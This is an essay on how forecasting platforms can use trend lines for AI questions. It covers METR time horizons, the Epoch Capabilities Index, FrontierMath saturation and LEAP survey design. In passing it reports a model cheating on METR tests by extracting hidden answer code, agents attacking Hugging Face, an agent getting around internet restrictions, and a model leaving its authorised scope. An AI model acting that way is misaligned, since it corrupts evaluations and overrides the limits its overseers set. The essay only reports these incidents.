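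METR's time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, was 12 hours. A chart without error bars would show this as a single dot above the trend. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Timothy B. Lee (2026) points out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, and quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." That interval covers 3.7 doublings, which is 11 months of progress at 89 days per doubling, or two years at 196 days.

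LEAP avoided part of this problem by asking about the 80% horizon, which falls on shorter tasks. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the critic Gary Marcus argues that METR's tasks leave plenty of room to measure progress if the standard is 80% success. Mythos, for example, had an 80% horizon of about three hours when its 50% horizon was at the edge of what METR could measure.

Cheating makes some values almost meaningless. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest model, and found a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

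The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the model's time horizon was between 11.3 and more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat. METR doesn't consider any of these values a reliable measure of the model's abilities. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, so a trend line starting from this model would depend far more on how cheating was scored than on the doubling time.

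Critics also doubt that the tasks represent real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin objects that they are contrived and that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compares the METR trend with internal data from Google and OpenAI. In that data, models succeed 80% of the time on research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after his adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's measure are 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI.

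Progress on the companies' own tasks is still fast. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. But a forecaster who expected METR's 80% horizon to apply to work inside OpenAI would have been badly wrong.

These objections matter less for a question that resolves on METR's own number, such as LEAP's. A line through METR's past numbers is the right kind of evidence there, even if the tasks are artificial. The same line could mislead on a question about how much research AI systems will do inside companies, where it would look just as authoritative.

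### An index of many benchmarks

A platform could avoid depending on one set of tasks by extrapolating a combined measure. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI updates as new scores appear, uses a method that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe. They took 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted one equation to all of them:

score = σ(*α* × (*C* − *D*))

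Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. σ is an S-shaped curve between 0% and 100%, so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Because easy and hard benchmarks share one scale, the series can continue after models have mastered any one benchmark.

The equation contains no dates, yet the capability of the best models turned out to rise in roughly a straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). That is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues also found a formula that converts capability into METR's 50% horizon in minutes:

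time horizon = exp(3.69 × *C* − 4.58)

GPT-5's capability is 2.65, so the formula gives a horizon of 181 minutes. METR's own estimates were 138 minutes with its old tasks and 214 with its new ones. A rise of 0.55 units multiplies the horizon by 7.6, doubling it about every four months, close to METR's 131 days since 2023. This agreement somewhat supports the middle line, but the two measures are not independent because Ho and colleagues fitted the conversion to METR's data.

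The index's steadiness can make a forecast look more precise than it is. Extrapolated three years to October 2028, the trend reaches about 4.4 units, which converts to a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. A modest spread on the index becomes an elevenfold spread in time horizon, the quantity that most forecasters can picture. Ho and colleagues themselves call the forecast naive because it doesn't account for what drives the trend.

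A single number also hides differences between skills. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra an overall score of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. On software benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. A platform that extrapolated from the overall index on a coding question would show the wrong model in the lead.

High index scores don't guarantee useful work either. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that top the index.

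### Which models count

Even for a single index and period, the slope depends on which models are included. In November 2026, METR reported on how much AI had sped up research at Anthropic, using the company's capability index. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model had given a figure of 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released.

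Including unreleased models also changes how the chart can be read. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump when Mythos arrived, with the same rate of progress before and after. He thinks that reading fails once the internal models are added.

In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart without trend lines, with public models only, and with only Anthropic's Opus models. In dprkay's view, a jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before also fits the data well. dprkay objected that METR's lines strongly framed the chart when readers could have interpreted the data without them. Readers of METR's report could compare its chart with other people's versions, but a forecaster on a busy question page will usually see only the one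 the platform chose.

### Computing power

Trends in computing power may not be a safer choice, even though they measure what developers put into a model instead of how it performs on a test. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 probably took less computation to train than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier the same year. Yet GPT-5 is 0.56 units more capable on the scale that Ho and colleagues use, which is about a year of normal progress.

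A line through the computation used for each of OpenAI's main models would therefore have been too high for GPT-5, and a forecaster who used it to judge capability would have drawn the wrong conclusion from the shortfall. GPT-5 would not have affected a question about the largest training run by any developer, because a smaller run does not change the record. The two series sound almost the same, so a platform would have to match the line to the exact wording of the question. Developers also seldom publish these figures, so outsiders have to estimate most of them.

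### Choosing the line for everyone

The reasonable trend lines differ so much that the platform makes a forecast by choosing one. On the LEAP question, the lines ranged from 3.7 to 10.9 hours, while the medians of the experts, the superforecasters and the public were within half an hour of each other. If the experts had moved 14% of the way toward the displayed line, as SAGE's volunteers did on average, their median would have stayed at about 3.4 hours with the 2019 line and risen to about 4.5 with the 2024 line. Whoever picked the starting year would have influenced the median more than any single panelist.

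The platform's staff could choose the line for each question. They know the resolution criteria, but they would be adding their own opinion to a forecast that people take to be the crowd's. The organisation that publishes the data understands it better, and METR has been open about the weaknesses of its numbers. Other publishers may have a stake in how the trend looks. Anthropic, for instance, removed from the November report most of the evidence METR considered most useful, and Infobae notes that the company was preparing to go public at the time. Anthropic said the removed material was confidential and might help other developers move faster.

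A third option is to write a rule before any questions open, such as "fit an exponential to the last three years of records". This stops anyone from picking a line to suit their own expectations. But the rule is still a forecast, and it applies to every question at once. On the LEAP question, a rule to use all the data would have given 3.7 hours, and a rule to use only data since 2024 would have given 10.9. A fixed rule is attractive because organisers can score it over many questions and replace it if it does badly, which is much harder with a series of individual judgments.

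The platform would show the uncertainty on a question like LEAP's most honestly by drawing all three lines, labeling each with the years it uses, and marking the confidence interval of the latest measurement. Forecasters would get less guidance than from a single line, since almost any answer between 3.5 and 11 hours would have some support. They may also pick the line they already agree with, as SAGE's volunteers tended to pick models that confirmed their view. A single line with a narrow band would be easier to read, but it would hide the choice of which years to use, which matters most.

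How often a platform should redraw the lines depends on how long the question stays open. METR's log has eight entries between February and May 2026, and the AI Futures Project plans to revise its estimates every quarter, so a line that a platform never updates will soon be out of date. But if LEAP had redrawn its lines on 8 May, people who answered in the last three days would have seen forecasts almost twice as high as everyone else had, and the organisers could not have pooled the answers as if they came from one survey. For a short survey, the organisers should probably keep the display fixed, put a date on it and tell panelists about important news separately. For a question that stays open for years, the platform could update the line whenever the source publishes, and keep the old versions so it can tell which line each forecaster saw.

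Automatic updates would be risky in either case. METR does not test every leading model, and METR (2026) based its capability testing of Claude Opus 5.5 in September on five separate tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly. A program that waited for the next time horizon could treat a gap in testing as a pause in progress. It would also have had no sound way to handle GPT-5.6 Sol, whose horizon was either 11 or 270 hours. Someone has to check each new point before it moves the line that every forecaster sees.

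## On which AI questions does extrapolation fail?

Even a carefully chosen trend line will fail on some questions. Benchmark scores are the simplest example. No model can score above 100%, so growth has to slow before scores reach that limit. Researchers call this saturation.

### Three curves through two scores

FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark. According to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位), most of the problems came from professors and postdocs, who each turned a few weeks of research into a question whose answer a computer can check. When Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In May 2026, *AI co-mathematician* reported that a system of cooperating agents built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 48%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had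 scored 97.6%.

Suppose a platform had drawn a trend line in May from the scores of 5% and 48%. A straight line gains 43 points in ten months, so it reaches about 65% four months later. An exponential multiplies the score by 9.6 in ten months and by about 2.5 in the next four, so it reaches 119%, which is impossible.

A logistic curve rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears 100%, while the odds of solving a problem grow by a constant factor each month. Those odds rose 17.5-fold in ten months, from 5:95 to 48:52, so they should rise about 3.1-fold in the next four, to 2.9 to 1, or 74%.

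| Curve through the July and May scores | Implied score in January 2026 | Forecast for September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 31% | 65% |
| Logistic | 23% | 74% |
| Exponential | 19% | 119% |
| Actual best score | 31% | 97.6% |

All three curves pass exactly through the July and May scores, so forecasters can't tell from those two scores which shape is right. Adding a score from January would not have helped. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a score of 31% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, which Epoch had tested by late January. That score falls right on the straight line, yet the straight line's forecast for September was further off than the logistic curve's. The exponential fits the January score worst, but capped at 100% it would have given the closest forecast for September.

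The test also changed between May and September. On 12 June, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). Two of the remaining 43 are public and don't count toward the score, so Astra's 97.6% is 40 out of 41. Scores rose across the board on the corrected set. GPT-5.5, which Epoch AI had used to look for the errors, scored about 75% in June, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* (2026). A good part of the rise from 48% therefore probably came from fixing the test.

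The errors had also lowered the highest possible score. At least 17 of the 48 problems that counted toward the old score were flawed, so if no system could score on a flawed problem, the maximum was about 65%. A logistic curve with that ceiling would have forecast 60% for September on the old set, or 92% of the sound problems, which is much closer to what Astra achieved. This reconstruction is rough, because systems may still have scored on a few flawed problems. A careful forecaster could have attempted it at the time, though, because Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice from 11 May that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

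Forecasts that assume scores will slow as they approach 100% can be too low or too high. On Tier 4, such a forecast would have been about 24 points too low. On SWE-bench Verified, the forecasters who expected an S-curve were too high. That puzzled Epoch AI, because models had collectively solved 87% of the problems and only 5% to 10% seemed flawed.

Estimated ceilings also go out of date. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* pooled many attempts by the models then available and found that extra attempts solved few new problems. Thirty-two runs of GPT-5 added only one problem that no other run had solved. By June 2026, Fable 5 had scored 87% on the corrected version of the easier tiers. The estimate may have been right for the earlier models, but it would have been a poor ceiling for forecasts about later ones.

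### When a test saturates but the ability doesn't

Epoch AI now considers Tier 4 saturated because AI systems have solved each of its problems at least once, but they are still a long way from solving mathematics. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) tested five AI systems on 68 unsolved problems from a collection named after the mathematician Paul Erdős. To get credit, a system had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. With a budget of $300 per problem, Astra solved two, or 3%.

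The same model therefore scores 98% on one set of research-level problems and 3% on another. A no-change forecast is now almost certain to be close for next year's best Tier 4 score, but it could be badly wrong for a question about what AI will contribute to mathematics next year. Showing the flat Tier 4 trend on that question would suggest to forecasters that progress had stopped.

This has happened repeatedly in mathematics. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* describes an OpenAI model that scored 55% on grade-school word problems about five years ago, when children aged nine to 12 scored 60%. By 2023 the test was easy for OpenAI's best model, and developers moved on to college entrance exams and school competitions. Each series of scores ends near the top of its scale, at about the time the next series begins with low scores.

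Tests also fail to distinguish between models at the bottom of the scale. Ho and colleagues point out that GPT-2 and its predecessor would both score 0% on FrontierMath, even though GPT-2 was much more capable. The Epoch Capabilities Index has no fixed maximum. Lee reports that Astra set a record of 170 on the index's mathematics part.

### When extrapolation ran ahead of events

Forecasts can also overestimate the pace of progress when there is no apparent ceiling. The authors based *AI 2027*, a scenario of AI progress from 2025 through 2027, on trend extrapolations, war games and their own judgment. In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they compared their predictions for 2025 with what happened and found that progress on measurable quantities was about 65% as fast as predicted.

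The individual results varied widely. In the scenario, the best SWE-bench Verified score rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual score reached only 74.5%, which was less than a fifth of the expected gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than the scenario's forecast for the leading companies.

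METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central forecast from METR's own model. It grew at only 0.66 times the pace shown on METR's published chart, because the chart contained an error. Readers who relied on that chart would have expected too much progress.

The overall figure of 65% depends on how the group averaged its results. A plain average of all 15 predictions gives 75%, but seven concerned computing power, which mostly kept pace, so the group averaged by category instead. Later in 2026 it raised its estimate to about 75%, after dropping some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. Because the scenario assumed that AI would increasingly speed up its own development, its record is better evidence about forecasts of accelerating growth than about simple trend lines.

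American firms have been slower to adopt AI than one might expect from capability charts. The share using it, as measured by the same Census Bureau question, rose from about 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok cited in August 2026. At that rate the share would take more than two years to double, whereas the leading AI companies' revenue grew almost fivefold in 2025.

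Extrapolating the adoption figures themselves might work well for a year or so, but adoption need not grow as fast as capability or revenue. Firms have to approve software, change how people work and persuade managers to pay before a new model affects the survey results. A few heavy users can also multiply a developer's revenue while most firms buy nothing.

### Jumps from near zero

Trend lines help least on a new benchmark, when every score is still close to zero. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, puts AI systems in unfamiliar interactive environments and compares the number of actions they need with the number people need. People can solve all the environments. The best score at release was about 0.5%, so a fitted line would have been almost flat.

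By late July, Claude Opus 5 had scored 30%. A logistic curve through the two scores forecasts roughly 65% for early September, when Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard setup. The forecast was good, but it only became available after most of the surprise had happened.

Even then, Astra's score depended on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and manages its memory. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that it can reuse earlier work. With it, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to keep needing more actions than people, even once they could solve the environments. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports the 99.9% score and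 calls the benchmark saturated. A forecasting question that didn't name the harness would have two possible answers, 37 points apart.

Early FrontierMath scores also rose faster than some expected. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), partly a recollection by one of the Tier 4 problem writers, describes a feeling at the launch of the earlier tiers that the problems would remain hard for AI for years and that machines would not score above 5%. Scores reached 10% to 25% within months. Epoch AI itself had suggested that AI might not solve some Tier 4 problems for decades.

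Ho and colleagues identify a reason for such surprises in their own index. When every model scores near zero, the data lie on the flat lower part of the S-curve, which makes a new benchmark look harder than it is. Anyone fitting a logistic curve to scores of 0% and 1% has to guess how far away the steep part is, and a small change in that guess can move the forecast from 5% to 80%.

### Limits outside the series

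Past values also leave out what makes growth possible, such as investment. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the record for computing capacity at a single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Three more years of that trend would multiply the record by about 35. The newsletter also puts investment in AI data centres, chips and networking equipment at about 0.8% of American GDP in early 2026. If computing became four times cheaper over those three years and investment otherwise grew in step with the record, investment would reach about 7% of GDP.

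Total investment doesn't have to grow as fast as the largest site, so this is not a forecast. But it shows why an extrapolation that looks reasonable over six months may not be reasonable over three years. Developers also need power stations, grid connections and advanced chip factories, all of which take years to build. A shortage of any of them may not show up in the series until growth has slowed.

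Some AI forecasters adjust their extrapolations for slower growth in inputs. The AI Futures Project calculated that if progress continued at 65% of the pace in its AI 2027 scenario, the move from fully automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in training computation and research staff moved those dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The group also thinks, with very wide uncertainty, that by early 2026 no leading company had done a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. Extrapolating from earlier training runs would probably have missed such a pause.

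Developers also slowed their own work in 2026. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and announced a broader pause in September after an agent got around its internet restrictions. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

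A short pause changes a forecast only slightly. If a quantity doubles every four months, a two-week pause lowers the forecast for any later date by about 8%, while a six-month pause lowers it by about 65%. Past data contain no information about how long a pause will last, but forecasters who follow the news may have some.

A shelved release affects a question about the best publicly available model, but it might not affect one about the best model any company has built. Hong has since tested a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, so even the public series may have been set back only briefly.

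### Sorting the questions

These cases suggest that trend lines are more useful for some kinds of question than for others. The table gives an AI example of each kind and the error a forecaster should expect.

| Kind of question | AI example | How well a trend serves | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured quantity, long series, near deadline | Computing capacity of the largest data centre in six months | Well | Wrong by one project, if a large site opens early or late |
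| Score with a maximum | Best score on a mathematics benchmark next quarter | Well in mid-scale, badly near either end | Too low before a take-off; impossible scores near the top |
| Threshold or date | When a model will complete month-long tasks 80% of the time | As a rough guide | Wrong by years if the slope changes |
| Social or economic effect | Share of American firms using AI | Only if the series measures the effect itself | Too high if the slope comes from capability |
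| One-off event | Whether a developer will shelve a release | Not at all | False precision from an unrelated series |

A trend line works well for the data-centre question because the series covers several doublings and the deadline is less than one doubling away. A quantity that doubles every seven months grows by about 80% in six months. If the true doubling time were nine months, growth would be about 60%, so the error would be tolerable. The main uncertainty is when particular sites will open, and forecasters can look for news about those.

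Questions about dates are harder because a small difference in the trend's slope adds up over the time it takes to reach the threshold. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) estimates that time horizons doubling every 170 days would reach month-long tasks at 80% reliability in about four years. Reaching them by the start of 2028 would require doubling every 96 days. In August 2025, nobody knew which doubling time would be closer to the truth.

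Errors on date questions are also lopsided. A faster trend can bring the date forward by a year or two, but a series that flattens below the threshold never reaches it. If the old Tier 4 problems did cap scores at about 65%, a question asking when a model would score 70% on that set would have had no answer. A forecaster who puts all the probability near the date when the trend line crosses the threshold ignores both this possibility and the chance that the organisers will change the test.

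Extrapolation often fails on questions about social and economic effects because the question has several plausible targets. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between what AI can do, where people deploy it, and how society changes as a result. In the survey they cite, researchers' median forecast was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. A benchmark trend is much more relevant to the first forecast than to the second.

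Even when the target is clear, extrapolation can fail because the data are poor. Epoch AI suggests that AI Digest's respondents forecast revenue and public concern less accurately than benchmarks partly because good data to extrapolate from was scarcer. Some respondents forecast public concern at more than eight times its actual level, expecting job losses and safety worries to draw attention.

Extrapolation fails on one-off events because they have no past series to extend. The median respondent to the survey gave a 40% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for models' ability to persuade people. OpenAI then removed persuasion from its risk framework, so the question had no valid answer. Past ratings would not have helped anyone predict the removal.

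### Can forecasters adjust?

Forecasters adjust trend lines for limits that the lines leave out, but on AI questions these adjustments have often made forecasts worse. This weakens the usual argument that a trend line doesn't have to be right because people can adjust for what it omits.

Forecasters can fail to account for a benchmark's maximum score even when they are given the information to work it out. AI Digest's survey listed the maximum for each of RE-Bench's seven tasks, but some respondents still forecast impossibly high scores. Epoch AI suspects they had not considered the limit at all. Having to average the seven maximums to find the overall limit may have made it easier to overlook.

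On the same question, respondents who relied on past rates of improvement mostly came fairly close. Those who forecast above the trend argued that developers would optimise heavily for such tasks or that new reasoning models would be well suited to them, while those who forecast below it gave little reason. In this case, at least, forecasts near the trend were more accurate than those that departed from it, though the explanations came from only a few dozen people.

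Experts who adjust a trend for good reasons can also be wrong. The Redwood Research post explains that its author had thought eight-hour time horizons plausible by August 2025 because developers were expanding reinforcement learning. When progress turned out slower, the author forecast a doubling time of 170 days for the next two years. METR later estimated a doubling time of about 130 days since 2023, so the author's forecasts had gone from too fast to too slow within a year. Many mathematicians underestimated AI progress on FrontierMath, where they judged the problems by how hard people would find them.

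Adjusting an extrapolation seems most likely to work when the reason is specific and easy to check. Epoch AI's notice about broken problems gave forecasters definite information about the ceiling of the Tier 4 series, and the two-week pause at OpenAI had a known length. A general feeling that growth can't last provides no date or number. It has led forecasters to predict too little on AI, though it might have stopped them from predicting too much on carbon capture.

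A bad line may also do limited damage if people give it as little weight as SAGE's volunteers gave a model. A forecaster who privately expected a Tier 4 score of 95% in September would have answered about 91% after seeing the straight line's 65%. But a forecaster with no view of their own could have simply adopted the 65%.

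## What other ways are there to supply a trend, and how could a platform compare them?

A tournament can supply a trend without showing everyone a fitted line. It can show only the past data, show several models, show a model to people who ask for it, or show one only after people have answered. It can also keep the model off the page and combine its forecast with the crowd's afterwards. No one seems to have tested these designs against each other on AI questions, but platforms already choose what to put on the page, and that choice can affect the answers.

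### What forecasters see now

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reproduces questions that LEAP's panelists answered in 2025. Most have a "Historical baseline" section. Panelists can type in their forecasts or drag points on a chart. The FrontierMath question asked for the best score at the start of 2026, 2028 and 2031. Its baseline was 19%, the best score as of April 2025. The page also had a chart and an explanation of how hard the problems were, but no fitted line.

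On some questions there was hardly a trend to show. The organisers had to estimate the share of American ride-hailing trips provided by self-driving cars, and got 0.27% by dividing one company's daily rides by a rough total for the whole market. The baseline for the share of new drug sales from drugs discovered with AI was zero, and nobody can fit a doubling time to either figure.

The electricity question came close to showing a default forecast. Panelists predicted the share of American electricity that AI would use, which the organisers put at 1% in 2024. The page also listed outside projections. In one, all data centres, including those that don't run AI, would use 6.7% to 12% of the country's electricity by 2028. Another gave 4.6% to 9.1% for 2030, and Epoch AI thought AI alone might reach about 10% by 2030. The median expert predicted 7% for 2030, well inside the range on the page.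 The experts may have anchored on the projections or found them convincing, but nobody can tell which without a second group that saw only the 1% figure.

Some of the baselines were wrong. Panelists forecasting the share of work hours that generative AI would assist saw a starting value of 2%, from an early version of a study. A later version gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. The median expert predicted 18% for 2030, nine times the value shown but only about four times the revised midpoint. A table of manual jobs listed the 2024 total as 4.53 million instead of 4.18 million. The page gave the correct growth rate of 2.67%, but calculating it from the listed totals would have given 11.3%.

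The organisers have also calculated trend lines without showing them on the question page. For white-collar jobs, they compared the median expert's forecast of 2% growth by 2030 with a trend extrapolation of 6.8%. The question page had shown only the change over the previous year, with links to the official data and projections.

The rules on open forecasting sites mostly concern the crowd's forecast. Metaculus hides it for a time after a question opens, while GJ Open shows its consensus graph. Metaculus has acknowledged that anyone who copied its community forecast would score well, and has considered a leaderboard that counts only each person's last forecast before the hidden period ends. None of this would affect a trend line in the background section, which forecasters would see from the first day.

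### The dispute over three scenarios

LEAP's first survey asked about the general pace of AI progress and described three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the "slow" one, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and write literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student. Household robots could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes. In the "rapid" one, no freelance programmer could outperform AI, which could do years of research in days, weeks or months. Panelists predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match.

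A few days after the results came out in November 2025, Yarrow (2025), a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, objected to this question in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*. Yarrow argued that even the slow scenario described AI close to human level. There was no option for little or no progress, so panelists might have taken the slow scenario as a minimum and adjusted upwards from it. Yarrow later pointed out that Metaculus forecasters did not expect household robots of this kind until 2032.

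One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" covers outcomes slower than the slow scenario, and that the panelists could understand this. More scenarios would have made the survey longer, and tired people answer less carefully. Some panelists even thought the slow scenario had already come true. Another commenter, who had recommended a grant to the Institute, argued that the answers showed no sign of a problem. On average, panelists gave 28% to the slow scenario and 23% to the rapid one. If they had found the slow scenario too ambitious, they would presumably have given it much more.

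Yarrow answered that if 95% had gone to the slow scenario, people could have cited that too, as proof that panelists had seen past the wording. The answers to one version of a question can't show how the answers to another version would have differed. This seems right, and it also applies to trend lines. A plausible median from forecasters who saw a trend line doesn't show that the line had no effect.

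Yarrow cites a 2023 survey by the same Institute in which estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2100 depended heavily on how the question was presented. The median answer was 5% when people answered in percentages. It was 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples of other rare events, such as being struck by lightning. The LEAP author objected that this was a problem of measuring very small probabilities, not of framing in general. That distinction is fair, and most AI questions don't involve such small probabilities, but the example still shows that reference points on a page can matter a great deal when people have little else to go on.

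A second objection concerned how the Institute reported the answers. It had written that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario, but the question asked what share of the panel would choose that scenario. Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress is 70% likely, and expects 80% of the panel to choose it if it happens and nobody to choose it otherwise. If the organisers score the answer by its squared error, as LEAP does with other single-number forecasts, the best answer is 0.7 × 80%, or 56%. Another panelist, with very different beliefs, might be certain that progress will be ambiguous and that 56% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario, and would give the same answer.

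By early December, the Institute had changed the wording but kept the number. The report now states that the average expert predicts 23% of panelists will say the rapid scenario fits best. One of the forecasters, who had on the forum described the answers as probabilities, admitted to having misread the question.

Nobody reran the question with a slower scenario, so we don't know whether the options changed the answers. But the options did show panelists what range the organisers considered plausible before they answered, and a single fitted line would do this even more directly. A platform that shows a fitted line should at least disclose it when reporting the crowd's forecast.

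### Five ways to supply a trend

The table compares the alternatives. The third column matters because a platform must recover the crowd's independent view to tell whether the model improved it.

| Design | What forecasters see | Does the platform learn what the crowd thinks without the model? | Extra work for forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past data only | A chart with no line | Yes | None |
| Several models with track records | Several lines and how far each has missed | No | More to read |
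| Model on request | A line, if they press a button | Only from those who don't press it | Very little |
| Forecast, model, revision | A line after their first answer | Yes | A second answer |
| Combining afterwards | A chart with no line | Yes | None |

A platform that shows only past data doesn't have to choose a curve or a starting year. Benjamin and colleagues cite research in which past data improved individual forecasts by reducing random error. The platform still has to choose the scale of the axis. On an ordinary scale, a quantity that doubles regularly looks flat for a long time and then rises steeply. On a logarithmic scale, where each step is a doubling, it forms a straight line that anyone can extend with a ruler.

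Past data may not be enough to prevent underprediction. LEAP's median expert predicted a FrontierMath score of 75% by 2030. Claude Fable 5 scored 87% in June 2026, though on a corrected set of problems. A fitted curve would have overpredicted instead. The best score had risen from about 2% to 19% in the few months before LEAP's baseline, and a logistic curve through those two values would have forecast more than 90% by the end of 2025, when the actual best score was about 41%.

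Showing several models lets forecasters see how much the choice of model matters, and a record of past errors gives them a reason to prefer one, but that record is hard to get. SAGE had 28 candidate models, and Benjamin and colleagues report that too few questions had answers in the first months to rank them reliably. The problem would be worse for AI tournaments, since only 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had answers after three years. A platform could instead test each model on historical data, by extending the trend from past dates and comparing it with what happened next. The test would have to use only the numbers available on each date. Using METR's re-estimated time horizons, for example, would give a 2024 forecast information that nobody had in 2024.

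Showing a model only on request avoids imposing it on people who don't want one. But comparing forecasters who request it with those who don't would be weak evidence of whether it helps, because those who request it may already be more careful. The platform could avoid this problem by prompting a random half of forecasters to look at the model. If the prompt raises the share who look from 20% to 60%, any difference between the halves comes from the extra 40% of forecasters who look, so the measured effect will be less than half of the effect on someone who looks. SAGE's participants rarely used the model controls they had, so the effect could be too small to detect.

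### A first forecast, then the model

In the fourth design, people make a forecast, see the model's, and can then revise their own. Berger and colleagues cite studies that used this order because people tend to accept bad advice from a machine and ignore good advice. Committing to an answer first makes people think about the question before they see the machine's number.

It also measures the model's influence directly. Suppose someone first forecasts a time horizon of 3.4 hours, sees a line that reaches 5.8, and changes their answer to 3.9. They have moved 0.5 hours across a gap of 2.4, or 21% of the way to the line. On SAGE, Abeliuk and colleagues could only infer this share.

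If the platform scores only the revised forecast, people have little reason to take care over the first. It could score both, or score one chosen at random when the question closes. Metaculus's idea of scoring the last forecast from the hidden period would have a similar effect. People may also stick to their first forecast to avoid contradicting themselves, which would make the model look less useful than it is.

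The main drawback of asking for every forecast twice is the time it takes. LEAP's surveys have five or six questions, and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each of the first three surveys. The number of experts who completed the survey fell by 23% between the first and the second. Asking twice might drive more of them away, though the platform could do it for only one or two questions in each survey.

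### Combining the model with the crowd afterwards

The main argument for not displaying the model is that the platform can get the same average by adding the model afterward. If everyone would give a displayed model 14% of the weight, the platform could instead collect independent forecasts and mix in the model at 14% itself. In the earlier example, four people's forecasts averaged 45, and seeing a model's forecast of 70 moved the average to 48.5. Giving the model 14% of the weight and the original average 86% also produces 48.5.

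With independent forecasts, however, the platform can choose the model's weight later. It can use 14%, 40%, or zero if it discovers that the data were wrong. If the forecasters have seen the model, the platform can't easily undo its influence, because it doesn't know how much weight they gave it on that question. Suppose they gave it 30%, so their average was 52.5. A platform that assumed 14% would estimate the crowd's own view at 49.7 instead of 45.

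The best weight can be far from what people choose. Suppose the crowd's forecasts typically miss by 10 points and the model's by 12, with a correlation of 0.3 between their errors. The combined error is then smallest with 37% of the weight on the model, which brings the typical error down to 8.7 points. With 14% on the model, it is 9.2. The best weight on the model is this high, even though the crowd is more accurate, because the model often errs in a different direction.

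The platform can also adjust a model's weight to the size of the crowd. Benjamin and colleagues first gave a model a fixed fraction of the crowd's weight, such as a quarter. Later, their best method counted it as eight average forecasters, or as four on questions without a data series. Counting it as eight gives it 44% of the weight if ten people have answered, 14% if 50 have, and less than 1% if 1,000 have. A displayed model's weight stays the same as the crowd grows.

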